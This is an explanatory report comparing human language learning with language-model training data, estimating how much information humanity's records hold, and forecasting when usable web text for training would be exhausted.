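Teaching by other people could also help. Adults speak to small children in short sentences about things in view, and respond to what they say. But Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. If simplified speech has special value, these models didn't benefit from it. Children of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, also hear very little speech addressed to them, according to a study that Bazin and colleagues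 cite. But studies of English-speaking children suggest that they learn little from speech they overhear.

The 2025 round also tested teaching directly by letting a small model learn from a larger one's feedback. In the winning entry, the small model wrote story endings, which a Llama model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 trained only on text.

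Feedback improved other skills more. Fewer than a million words of these exchanges improved the storytelling model's narratives and its tracking of objects about as much as training on 100 million tokens would have. In another experiment, training on conversations between children and their carers helped a model choose suitable replies but didn't change its grammar score. Teaching may therefore explain more about how children learn to use language than about how they learn its grammar. The Llama teacher had trained on trillions of tokens, so the gains from its feedback also relied on a very large corpus.

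### Do brains learn in a different way?

People have far more synapses per word they encounter than language models have parameters per word of training text. A person with 10^14 synapses who has encountered 350 million words has nearly 300,000 synapses per word, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about one parameter for every 17 words.

According to the scaling laws for current models, making a model larger cannot make up for a lack of text. In the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, limited data added 0.11 bits per token to Chinchilla's loss. This amount grows 2.3-fold with each tenfold reduction in training tokens, reaching about 2 bits for 350 million words, or about 440 million tokens. Even an infinitely large model that read this text once would have a loss of 4.7 bits per token, compared with Chinchilla's 2.85.

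People manage with this amount of text without becoming excellent predictors. Branwen notes that even small models such as GPT-2 seem to beat people at predicting the next token, yet are much worse at almost everything else, and suggests that people predict better where it matters. A reader who misses the exact wording of a sentence may still grasp who did what to whom. Next-token training doesn't directly reward a model more for learning who did what to whom than for learning the exact wording, so the model may use much of its text to learn details that people ignore.

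Branwen proposes that brains learn by making large adjustments to a huge network from a small but varied set of experiences. Such a learner would perform badly for a long time and forget most details, but eventually settle on rules that apply widely. Testing this would mean training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. Branwen thinks the idea is probably wrong, and for it to be right, large models would have to not be bound by the limit in the scaling formula.

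Smaller changes have had measurable effects. Brasoveanu and colleagues added a component that handles the relation between two words separately from the words themselves. Trained on 10 million words, their best model with this component scored 70.7% on BLiMP, compared with 68.2% for the best ordinary model. Giving the GPT-2 baseline ten times as much text raised its score by 9.5 points. If each doubling of the text raises the score by the same amount, the new component helped slightly less than doubling the text would.

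### What does the gap prove?

People acquire a language, and the ability to reason with it, after encountering only about 350 million words, so intelligence doesn't always require trillions. But every person who has done this also had a body, an inherited brain and other people, so 350 million words may not be enough for a system that learns from words alone.

The best way for AI developers to narrow the gap depends on its cause. If people need less text mainly because they also learn through their senses, models may need other kinds of data in place of text. If the genome gives people the advantage, developers would have to find a few billion bits or less of useful structure, which could be a short program or could take a very long search to find. If brains have a better learning method, developers might be able to use it on the text they already have. Developers can't choose among these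 approaches from the size of the gap, because it is the same whichever explanation is right.

The gap also doesn't show that current methods can be improved enough to close it. GPT-BERT got ten times as much value from text as GPT-2 did, and it would take nearly five such tenfold gains, multiplied together, to reach a factor of 75,000. That gain was also measured against a weak baseline, on tests of fairly basic abilities. Methods that help small models may help large ones less. Brasoveanu and colleagues note that in earlier work, the relational component saved a model with about 350 million parameters the equivalent of 0.07 bits per token on web text, and saved larger models less.

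## How much information do all human records hold?

In 2007, the world's books, photographs, tapes, discs and drives could hold about 2.3 × 10^21 compressed bits, 23 million times the size of the largest disclosed training corpora. Total capacity in 2026 is probably close to 2 × 10^23 compressed bits. Most of that space holds video, pictures, machine data and copies, and some of it is empty. One copy of every printed book, saved as text, would take up about 5 × 10^13 compressed bits, half the size of those corpora.

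Estimates of the world's information are hard to compare because the researchers who made them had different purposes. Some counted how much information people had produced, and others counted how much people's devices could hold. Some tried to leave out copies, and some included unrecorded telephone calls.

### Is there room to save everything?

In 1997, Lesk wanted to know whether computers would soon have room to save everything. He started with the Library of Congress. People usually put its size at 20 terabytes, which counts only its 20 million books, at one megabyte each. Lesk added 13 terabytes of photographs, 200 of maps, 500 of films and almost 2,000 of sound recordings. This brought the total to about 3,000 terabytes, or 3 petabytes, of which books were less than 1%.

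For the rest of the world, Lesk mostly estimated what people produce in a year. If 40 million American office workers each write one megabyte a year, they produce 40 terabytes. The US had about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplied by four and got 160 terabytes a year for all the world's writing. Books and newspapers made up perhaps one terabyte of that total. The total is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus, which takes up 132 terabytes as a text file.

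Lesk also got 40 terabytes for the US from the amount of paper it manufactures, but only because he made an arithmetic error. His assumptions give about 420 terabytes, so the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

Pictures and sound took up far more space. Lesk put the world's photographs at 520 petabytes a year, but this seems to be another slip, because 52 billion photographs at the 10 kilobytes he allowed for each would take up a thousandth of that. His largest item was American telephone calls, which would fill 4,000 petabytes a year if somebody recorded them all. He concluded that the world had a few thousand petabytes of information, and thought a colleague's guess of 12,000 was not unreasonable. Both totals include things people had only said or broadcast as well as things they had stored.

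### How much of it is new?

Lyman and Varian (2000), at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that the world produced and stored 1 to 2 exabytes of original material in 1999. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes. They tried to exclude copies, so a new film counted once, however many prints went to cinemas. Printed matter of all kinds made up about 0.003% of the total.

Lyman and Varian had to do a lot of guesswork to separate originals from copies, because they knew how much disk space manufacturers had shipped but not what people had put on it. For their upper estimate, they counted all the new space as holding original data. For their lower estimate, they counted only 1% of the space on personal computers, since most of those disks held the same programs, and 65% of the space on the largest company servers. They left out most magnetic tape because people used it mainly to back up disks.

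Their estimates also depended heavily on the format they chose for each kind of material. By their figures, an average book takes up 40 megabytes as scanned pages, 8 megabytes as compressed scans, and 1 megabyte as plain text. Everything original that the world put on paper in a year, including office documents worth keeping, came to 240 terabytes as compressed scans but only 24 terabytes as text.

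The Berkeley researchers repeated the study in *How Much Information? 2003* and found that people stored about 5 exabytes of new information in 2002, 92% of it on magnetic media, mostly hard disks. They also raised their estimate for 1999 to between 2 and 3 exabytes. Separately, they found that people transmitted almost 18 exabytes of new information by telephone, radio, television and the internet. Telephone calls made up 17.3 exabytes of this.

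The figure of 17.3 exabytes is for the calls stored as audio. Lesk allowed 56,000 bits per second for a call, and people say about 120 words a minute on the telephone. At those rates, transcripts of all the calls would take up about 27 petabytes, less than a six-hundredth as much. That is still about 200 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus, but people record very little of what they say.

### An inventory of 60 technologies

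The figure of 2.3 × 10^21 bits comes from Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They wanted to know how quickly capacity had grown between 1986 and 2007, so they measured how much the world's devices could hold, whether the contents were original or copied. Of the 60 technologies they covered, 25 are for storage, including books, newsprint, X-rays, vinyl records, hard disks, memory cards and floppy disks.

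They made the calculation for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, using more than 1,100 sources for the whole inventory. For storage, it has four steps:

1. Count the devices of each kind and multiply by how much each one can hold.
2. Convert anything analog into binary digits. For a television picture, they worked out how many digits it takes to describe everything the screen can show. They preferred this to scanning, because a scan of a page also records the texture and wrinkles of the paper.
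3. Estimate how much of each device's content is text, sound, still images or video, and which compression program people typically used for each at the time.
4. Adjust the result to the best compression available in 2007.

For each kind of device and content, this amounts to

$$\text{information} = \text{devices} \times \text{capacity of each} \times \frac{\text{compression in use}}{\text{best compression in 2007}}$$

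Hilbert and López give the example of one megabyte of disk space used for video. The best compression program in 2007 could make video 60 times smaller. If people stored video uncompressed in 1986, a megabyte of disk held only a sixtieth of an optimally compressed megabyte. Typical programs made video 20 times smaller in 1993 and 27 times smaller in 2000, so the same space held a third of an optimally compressed megabyte and then 0.45. By 2007 ordinary users had the best program, and the space held a full optimally compressed megabyte, 60 times as much video as in 1986.

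They treated compression as optimal if no program in 2007 could compress the data further without people noticing a loss in quality. Programs for sound and video reach this level partly by discarding details that people can't see or hear. Text compression has to preserve every letter, so a compressed bit of video isn't quite equivalent to a compressed bit of text.

The result for 2007 was 290 exabytes (2.9 × 10^20 bytes, or 2.3 × 10^21 bits). Storage had grown by 23% a year since 1986. A year later, Hilbert and López revised the total to 309 exabytes (2.5 × 10^21 bits) and the growth rate to about 25%. The revision hardly matters for a comparison with training corpora, but the growth since 2007 does. In Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, Hilbert said storage was doubling about every three years and had probably reached 600 exabytes by early 2011.

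If storage capacity continued to grow 25% a year from the revised total, it would have reached 7 zettabytes (7,000 exabytes) in 2021. The market research company International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated that year's installed storage capacity at 7.9 zettabytes in its *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*. IDC didn't adjust its figure for compression, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that growth continued at about that rate.

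Another five years of 25% annual growth brings the total to about 21 zettabytes, or 1.7 × 10^23 bits, in 2026. The usual figure of more than 10^21 bits is true but badly out of date, because it counts storage devices from 2007. Comparing it with training corpora from 2026 gives a ratio of 23 million, while using 2026 for both gives nearly two billion.

### How much data does the world create each year?

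IDC's best-known figures, for what it calls the Global DataSphere, are much larger than its estimates of storage capacity because they include all the data that the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes in a year (IDC, 2025). Streaming video adds to the total every time somebody watches it, even if no copy is kept.

IDC put the DataSphere at 33 zettabytes in 2018 and expected it to reach 175 in 2025. It has grown faster than that. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), gives a rate of 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025, or 218 zettabytes (1.7 × 10^24 bits) over the year. IDC expects the rate to reach 17.1 petabytes per second in 2029.

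Only about a tenth of this is original, according to Larini. The proportion has changed little since 2020, when IDC estimated a ratio of about nine units of replicated data to one of unique data. Help Net Security's *How much of the data created and replicated should be stored?* reports that the world created or replicated 64.2 zettabytes in 2020, but saved less than 2% of it into the following year. That is at most 1.3 zettabytes, or about a sixth of the 7.9 zettabytes of storage that existed in 2021.

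The DataSphere is a poor guide to how much data a model could learn from, because most of that data is gone before anybody could collect it.

### Why is so little of it text?

Text takes up much less space than video. Hilbert and López calculate that one minute of television contains as many compressed bits as 7.75 to 19 million written words, depending on the kind of television set. At their rate for digital television, a corpus of 10^14 compressed bits is equivalent to about 18 months of a single channel. *How Much Information? 2003* reports that the world's television stations made 31 million hours of original programmes a year, equivalent to about 2,400 such corpora.

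Copies make up much of the rest. Hilbert and López compared each medium's share of total capacity in 2000 with its share of original material in the Berkeley estimates. Film held 7.7% of the original material but only 0.64% of capacity, because people mainly use film to take new pictures. Optical discs held 0.002% of the original material but 10.5% of capacity, since most discs are copies of the same albums, films and programs. The gap is even wider for television. The Berkeley researchers found 69 petabytes of original television in 2002, while Hilbert and López estimate that the world's television sets displayed 1.1 million petabytes in 2000, counting each programme once for every set that showed it.

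Some of this capacity is empty space, because Hilbert and López had no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were and counted every disk as full.

Machines also produce a lot of data for other machines, such as program files, sensor readings and computer logs. Lesk expected this kind of data to fill most storage after 2000, when disks and tapes could hold more than people could write, say or photograph. He predicted that no one would ever look at the typical piece of information. IDC's *The Digital Universe in 2020* estimated that people had analysed only half a percent of the world's digital data in 2012. Machine logs often consist of characters that a language model could process, but they contain little information about the world beyond the machine.

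### The text of all printed books

The number of books in the world is uncertain. Lyman and Varian started with the 26 million books in the Library of Congress. They assumed the US produces 40% of the world's printed material, so they divided 26 million by 0.4 to get 65 million titles. At one megabyte of plain text each, that is 65 terabytes, or about 16 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, the text compresses to 4.9 × 10^13 bits.

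The division is crude because the library also buys foreign books and doesn't keep everything that Americans publish. Estimates of the library's holdings differ too. *How Much Information? 2003* counts 19 million books and other printed items, which would give only 48 million titles worldwide.

One megabyte may also be too much for an average book. Lyman and Varian assumed 300 pages, so each page would need 3,300 characters to fill a megabyte, but they allowed only 2,500 for a page of an office document. The 2003 study puts the library's 19 million printed items at 10 terabytes, or about half a megabyte each.

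On the other hand, at the rate of 968,735 new titles a year that Lyman and Varian counted, publishers would have released another 25 million books between 2000 and 2026. Self-publishing has probably added more.

| Assumption | Titles (millions) | Megabytes each | Total (terabytes) | Tokens (trillions) | Compressed bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and shorter books | 48 | 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
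| Lyman and Varian's figures | 65 | 1 | 65 | 16 | 4.9 × 10^13 |
| With new titles to 2026 | 90 | 1 | 90 | 23 | 6.8 × 10^13 |

All three totals are between 20% and 70% of a 10^14-bit training corpus. Even if the true total were five times the largest of these, all printed books would contain only a few times as much text as one model now trains on.

An older estimate is lower still. In *Responses to How Much Information Is There In the World?*, the physicist Philip Morrison describes a private study that Harvard's president, James Conant, began in October 1945. Conant feared that nuclear war would destroy most of the world's cities and wanted to know what it would take to preserve all human information in print. A Harvard librarian concluded that it would take 2.5 billion pages, covering every language.

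At 300 pages per book, that is about 8 million books. Even if publishers had released half a million more titles every year until 2000, the total would have been only about 36 million, roughly half of Lyman and Varian's figure. The librarian may have left out books that seemed not worth saving, or Lyman and Varian's figure may be too high. Either way, the text of all books would be within a factor of ten of a current corpus.

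The largest corpora are about as big as the world's books mainly because they contain so much web text and code, so their size doesn't show that developers have trained on most books. Microsoft, for example, had only 0.6 trillion unique tokens of books and journals available for MAI-Thinking-1, about 4% of the 16 trillion tokens in Lyman and Varian's 65 million titles.

By Lyman and Varian's figures, newspapers print 2.5 terabytes of text a year, compared with 1 terabyte for new books. A century of newspapers at that rate would come to 250 terabytes, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus. Much of that text would be repeated, because newspapers carry many of the same agency reports, share prices and advertisements.

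Unpublished writing holds even more data. Lyman and Varian estimated that people sent 610 billion emails a year, which would take up about 11,000 terabytes. The number of tokens in web pages that developers could train on needs a separate estimate.

### The memories of everyone alive

Lesk also estimated how much people remember in total. He took Landauer's figure to be about 200 megabytes per person, multiplied it by 6 billion people, and got 1,200 petabytes. Landauer's rounded figure is 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, per person. For the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the total is 8 × 10^18 bits, or 1,000 petabytes. This is slightly less than Lesk's total because the smaller figure per person outweighs the growth in population.

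This total counts a fact once for every person who knows it. Hundreds of millions of people know that Paris is the capital of France, but a record of everything that people know would need to include it only once. Shannon's theory has a general rule for this. The information in several memories taken together can't be more than the sum of the information in each:

$$H(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n) \le H(X_1) + H(X_2) + \dots + H(X_n)$$

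Here *X*₁ is the first person's memory, *X*₂ the second person's, and so on. The two sides are equal only if no one's memory would help predict anyone else's. People share languages, schools, television programmes and relatives, so the total must be lower than the sum. If Landauer's figure is right, living people together know at most 8 × 10^18 bits.

Nobody has measured how much people's memories overlap, but the overlap would have to be extreme to bring the total close to the size of a training corpus. If 90% of what each person remembers were the same for everybody, that part would count only once, but the remaining 10% would still add up to 8 × 10^17 bits, or 8,000 times a 10^14-bit corpus.

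Living people almost certainly remember far more distinct information than any corpus contains. For their combined total to be as small as the corpus, each person could have only about 12,500 bits that nobody else had. A person learns that much in less than two hours at the two bits per second that Landauer estimated. Much of what people remember is of little use to anyone else, such as what a neighbour looks like or where somebody keeps the spare key.

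The world's storage devices have long been able to hold more than everyone remembers. Lesk found in 1997 that the two amounts were about equal, and expected the world to have enough disks and tapes to hold everything people remembered. By 2007, the world's devices could hold nearly 300 times as much as 8 billion people remember.

### The totals compared with a training corpus

The last column of this table compares each total with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus, measuring both in compressed bits or both in stored bits. The corpus is 10^14 bits when compressed, or 132 terabytes as stored. Comparisons in stored bits make the world's records look smaller relative to the corpus, because a plain text file is about ten times its compressed size, while people usually save pictures and video already compressed. Only the first row is entirely text.

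| Total | What it counts | Bits | Kind of bit | Multiple of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All printed books (65 million titles) | Content, one copy of each | 4.9 × 10^13 | Compressed | 0.5 |
| Memories of 8 billion people | Content, including overlap | 8 × 10^18 | Roughly compressed | 80,000 |
| Lyman and Varian, 1999 (upper figure) | New originals stored in a year | 1.6 × 10^19 | Stored | 15,000 |
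| *How Much Information? 2003*, 2002 | New originals stored in a year | 4 × 10^19 | Stored | 38,000 |
| Lesk, 1997 (upper figure) | Content, including unrecorded telephone calls | 9.6 × 10^19 | Stored | 90,000 |
| Hilbert and López, 2007 | Storage capacity, full or empty | 2.3 × 10^21 | Compressed | 23 million |
| IDC, 2021 | Storage capacity, full or empty | 6.3 × 10^22 | Stored | 60 million |
| Larini, 2025 | Data created or copied in a year, mostly not kept | 1.7 × 10^24 | Stored | 1.6 billion |

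## How much human text is left to train on, and when would it be used up?

The web pages that search engines list contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Perhaps a fifth of that text is useful for training. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that by about 2028 a single training run would use all of the useful text several times over. The largest disclosed corpora have barely grown since April 2025, and at their recent rate of growth the text would last into the 2030s. But the companies with the most computing power don't disclose their corpora, which could be several times larger.

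### How much text is on the web?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web by multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text per page, then converting bytes to tokens.

Google doesn't publish the number of pages in its index, but it can be estimated from search results. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should have about 250 billion pages. Repeating this with 100 words, from common to rare, gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Part of the uncertainty comes from inconsistencies in Google's counts. Its search page showed about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface used for the estimate.

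For the text on each page, they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which many developers build their corpora. An average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. The whole page is 10 to 20 times larger, but the rest is mostly layout code and scripts. At four bytes per token, the indexed web has

$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

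or about 440 trillion. The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median is probably higher because the uncertainty is lopsided. They allowed for anywhere from 2 to 5 bytes per token, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 3.2 bytes, which would give about 550 trillion tokens.

The same calculation gives about 130 trillion tokens (95% interval 100 to 260 trillion) for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion unique addresses. Epoch AI says elsewhere that Common Crawl has hundreds of trillions of words, which is consistent with counting pages again each time the archive saved them. All 250 billion saved pages contain about 350 trillion words.

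Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the whole web, including text behind logins that search engines can't see, from how much people upload. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user uploaded the same amount every year, multiplied that amount by the number of internet users in each year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens (95% interval 1,900 to 5,200 trillion). This is best read as an upper limit for the indexed web, since developers can't access most of the rest.

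### How much of it is worth training on?

A lot of web text is spam, boilerplate or lists of products, and training on it can make a model worse. Villalobos and colleagues lowered their estimate of usable text to account for this, based on two filtering experiments. In one, removing about 30% of a web dataset, along with the duplicates, produced a corpus that trained better models than hand-picked sources did. In the other, much stricter experiment, researchers filtered part of Common Crawl down to 20% of its original size, then discarded half of what was left according to how well a model could predict it. Training on the remaining 10% gave the best results, and putting the other half back didn't help.

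From this they judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They had to rely on judgement because there is no agreed measure of quality. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 20%, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens of the indexed web.

They then adjusted for repetition, since a model can learn more from a second or third pass through the same text. An earlier scaling law implied that repeated passes could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much as one pass. They lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of passes, and the later ones would add almost nothing. Their summary of the paper describes the increase as two- to fivefold. Multiplying 100 trillion tokens by the geometric mean of that range, about 3.2, gives 320 trillion, close to the published effective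 stock of about 300 trillion. The 90% interval for the published estimate is 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The effective stock is the length of a single-pass corpus that would be as useful as several passes through the good part of the web, so it is not a count of distinct text. The table converts each estimate at 32 stored bits and 3 compressed bits per token.

| Estimate | Tokens (trillions) | Stored bits | Compressed bits | Multiple of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion |
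|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 4.2 × 10^15 | 3.9 × 10^14 | 4 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 15 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 9.9 × 10^16 | 9.3 × 10^15 | 94 |
| Usable part of the indexed web, counted once | 100 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 |
| Effective stock, with credit for repeats | 300 | 9.6 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^14 | 9 |

The compressed figures could be too high. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by an AI company, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 0.40 bits per byte to predict research papers it wasn't trained on, or 1.6 bits for a four-byte token. Accounting for duplicate pages would further lower the compressed sizes in the first three rows.

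How much text seems to be left depends on which of the last two rows is used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is a ninth of the effective stock but a third of the distinct usable text. The second comparison slightly overstates how much distinct text developers have used, because their totals include repeats. Microsoft's 30 trillion training tokens for MAI-Thinking-1 contained at most 17 trillion distinct tokens, about a sixth of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

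### How fast was demand expected to grow?

The supply of human text grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year. They based this range on the number of internet users, which rises by only a few per cent a year, and the size of Google's index, which has stayed about the same for a decade. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics to argue that web text grows roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially.

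The first of two forecasts of demand extends the historical trend. Among about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion.

The second starts from computing power. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula used earlier for undisclosed corpora implies that a run of *C* operations uses

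$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

tokens. For a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, 20*C*/6 is 1.67 × 10^29, and its square root is 4.1 × 10^14. That is 410 trillion tokens, in a model with about 20 trillion parameters. It is also about the size the effective stock would reach by 2028 if the web grew 5% a year.

The two methods agree until about 2030. After that, the second projects slower growth because it allows for limits on money, chips and electricity. Villalobos and colleagues weighted the methods equally. Their median estimate for when a training run would be as large as the whole effective stock was 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032.

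The date when the text would be used up depends less on the size of the web than one might expect, because if corpora grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock three times larger lasts only another 15 months. Such a rough estimate of the web could therefore support a fairly narrow range of dates. The growth rate is the forecast's weakest assumption.

### What if developers train small models on more text?

Villalobos and colleagues also built a simple model of an AI company's profits to see how far developers might exceed the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends when training small models that are cheap to run. If customers mainly want quality, the company should stay near the Chinchilla ratio, but if a lower price brings in many more customers, it can be profitable to train on 100 times as many tokens per parameter.

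For the same computing power, a model trained on five times as many tokens per parameter is smaller, so it takes only √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That would bring the date forward by one year, to 2027, with a training run of 6 × 10^27 operations. At 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the text would have run out in 2025.

Some developers have gone that far. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 2,800 tokens per active parameter, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Because the model is small, this took a corpus of only 45 trillion tokens, which included images, and did not use up the supply of text. The 2025 date assumed that developers would do this with their largest training runs.

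### How has the forecast done so far?

The first version of the forecast, from 2022, put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that models would use it all by 2024. But in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and developers still had plenty of text left. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that high-quality text meant an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that training on carefully filtered web pages could work better than training on curated text, which raised their estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Counting the benefit of training on the same text more than once raised it again. Together, these two findings about training methods delayed the predicted date by four years.

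The demand side of the 2024 version can be tested against later models. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, growth of 2.4-fold a year implies 36 trillion by April 2025 and 86 trillion by April 2026. The first figure matches Alibaba's Qwen3, released that month and trained on 36 trillion. The second was far too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was trained on 33 trillion, and Meituan reports just over 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0.

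Starting from Llama 3 is a slightly harsh test of the trend, because its corpus was larger than the 10 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues took as typical of the largest corpora. Starting from 10 trillion, the trend gives 58 trillion for 2026, and disclosed corpora are well short of that too.

This doesn't show whether 300 trillion is a good estimate of the stock, because the forecast depended on the trend in corpus size continuing, and among disclosed corpora it stopped.

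### Why did disclosed corpora stop growing?

The developers who disclose their corpora may not have the largest ones. Meituan trained *LongCat-2.0*, which uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, on more than 35 trillion tokens. That works out to about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times as many. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of that size would use 41 trillion tokens. At Meituan's ratio of about 730 tokens per active parameter, it would use about 250 trillion, which is most of the effective stock.

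The figure for Grok 4 is probably below 250 trillion tokens, because some of the computing power may have gone into reinforcement learning rather than training on human text. Still, public information can't rule out that somebody has already trained on a large part of the stock, or that nobody has trained on more than 50 trillion tokens.

A second possibility is that training on text has become a smaller part of developing a model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. If pretraining runs stop growing, the Chinchilla rule no longer requires larger corpora. Under that rule, even 10^27 operations would have required only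 58 trillion tokens, so a lack of text is unlikely to have limited GPT-5, unless OpenAI meant to use far more tokens per parameter.

Better methods may also have reduced the need for text. Magic reports matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model, the version before any later training, with about 50 times less computation. The reduction was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics. If Magic used DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to parameters, a 50-fold reduction in computation would mean about seven times fewer tokens.

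However, efficiency doesn't have to reduce demand for text. Magic used ten times as much computing power on its next model and got a better one. A developer who can do more with each token may need fewer tokens, but also has a reason to collect more. Efficiency explains how models improved while their training corpora stayed the same size, but not why well-funded developers left usable text unused.

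The remaining explanation is that the best text has run short even though text in general has not. Microsoft's choices fit this explanation, since it trained on its mathematics data more than five times but left most of its multilingual web text unused. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists high-quality code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English as areas where data is acutely scarce. If this is right, Villalobos and colleagues' single discount for quality is too crude, because another trillion tokens of hotel reviews, even well-written ones, would do little to make a model better at mathematics.

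This last explanation best fits the public evidence for the developers who disclose, and secrecy is the most likely reason the record of the very largest runs looks flat.

### When would the text run out on current figures?

The table shows when a corpus of 33 trillion tokens in April 2026 would reach three possible sizes of the effective stock at three yearly growth rates: 3.7-fold, Epoch AI's more recent estimate; 2.4-fold, the trend in the forecast; and 1.5-fold, the average from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

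| Growth per year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | Early 2027 | End of 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 2.4-fold | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.5-fold | Early 2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2034 |

The middle row gives almost the same date as the original forecast, even though corpora are smaller than it predicted. If they grow 2.4-fold a year, starting from 33 trillion instead of the forecast 58 trillion delays the date by only about eight months. Each further year without growth would postpone every date by one year.

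Only the bottom row is based on how disclosed corpora have grown since 2024, and even its rate may be too fast, because nearly all of that growth came in the first year. The upper two rows require developers to return to a pace they haven't shown publicly since April 2025. Growth in computing power gives some support for such a return. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, corpora would grow by the square root of that, about 2.2-fold a year. But this applies only to compute used for training on text corpora.

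The column for 100 trillion tokens also shows roughly when a developer would have to repeat text, because that is the estimated amount of distinct usable text. Developers already repeat their best sources, so they are unlikely to notice a particular day when the text runs out.

### Has the world reached "peak data"?

Two well-known figures have said that human data ran out earlier than any of these dates. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". A few weeks later, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that all human data for AI training had been exhausted. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and objects that "running out" is the wrong description, because models are using data in more dynamic and more private ways.

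Musk's claim is wrong if taken literally. The largest corpus known at the time, which Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, was about 18 trillion tokens. Even a secret xAI corpus ten times as large would have covered only about 35% of the indexed web and 6% of the whole web. Three months later Alibaba disclosed a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, double its previous one. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the leading companies had already collected most of the public text they considered worth having.

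Sutskever's phrase fits the evidence better. Oil production can peak while most of the oil is still in the ground, because what remains is harder to extract or of lower quality. The disclosed corpora have followed roughly that pattern since April 2025, staying at a third of the usable text as developers repeat good sources rather than using up the weaker ones. But one year is a short record, and the secret corpora may still be growing.

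Other papers treat the shortage as settled. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) states that computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, but it uses this claim to motivate its method for making more data and doesn't measure it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more careful. It describes as undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that could meaningfully improve them, but points out that simulations, interaction and model-generated text can all expand with computing power.

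Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when the text is used up, because they expect companies to put far more money into alternatives as text becomes scarce. Their paper also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 gave a 10% chance that insufficient data would cause scaling to stagnate. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, was less optimistic in Fortune (2024), where he compared the use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" and said AI might struggle to keep its pace once the text ran out.

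### Blocked sites and lost pages

The estimates of the stock include text on the web that developers aren't permitted to take. Many site owners now ask AI companies to keep their crawlers away, usually with a small file called robots.txt that lists which programs may visit which pages. A crawler can ignore the file, so some owners also block crawlers or require a login.

Even if blocking removed half of the effective stock, the forecast date would come forward by less than ten months at 2.4-fold annual growth. The bigger loss is probably in quality, since publishers that pay people to write have the most reason to block. Blocking also doesn't remove the copies that developers already have, which gives an advantage to companies that crawled the web early.

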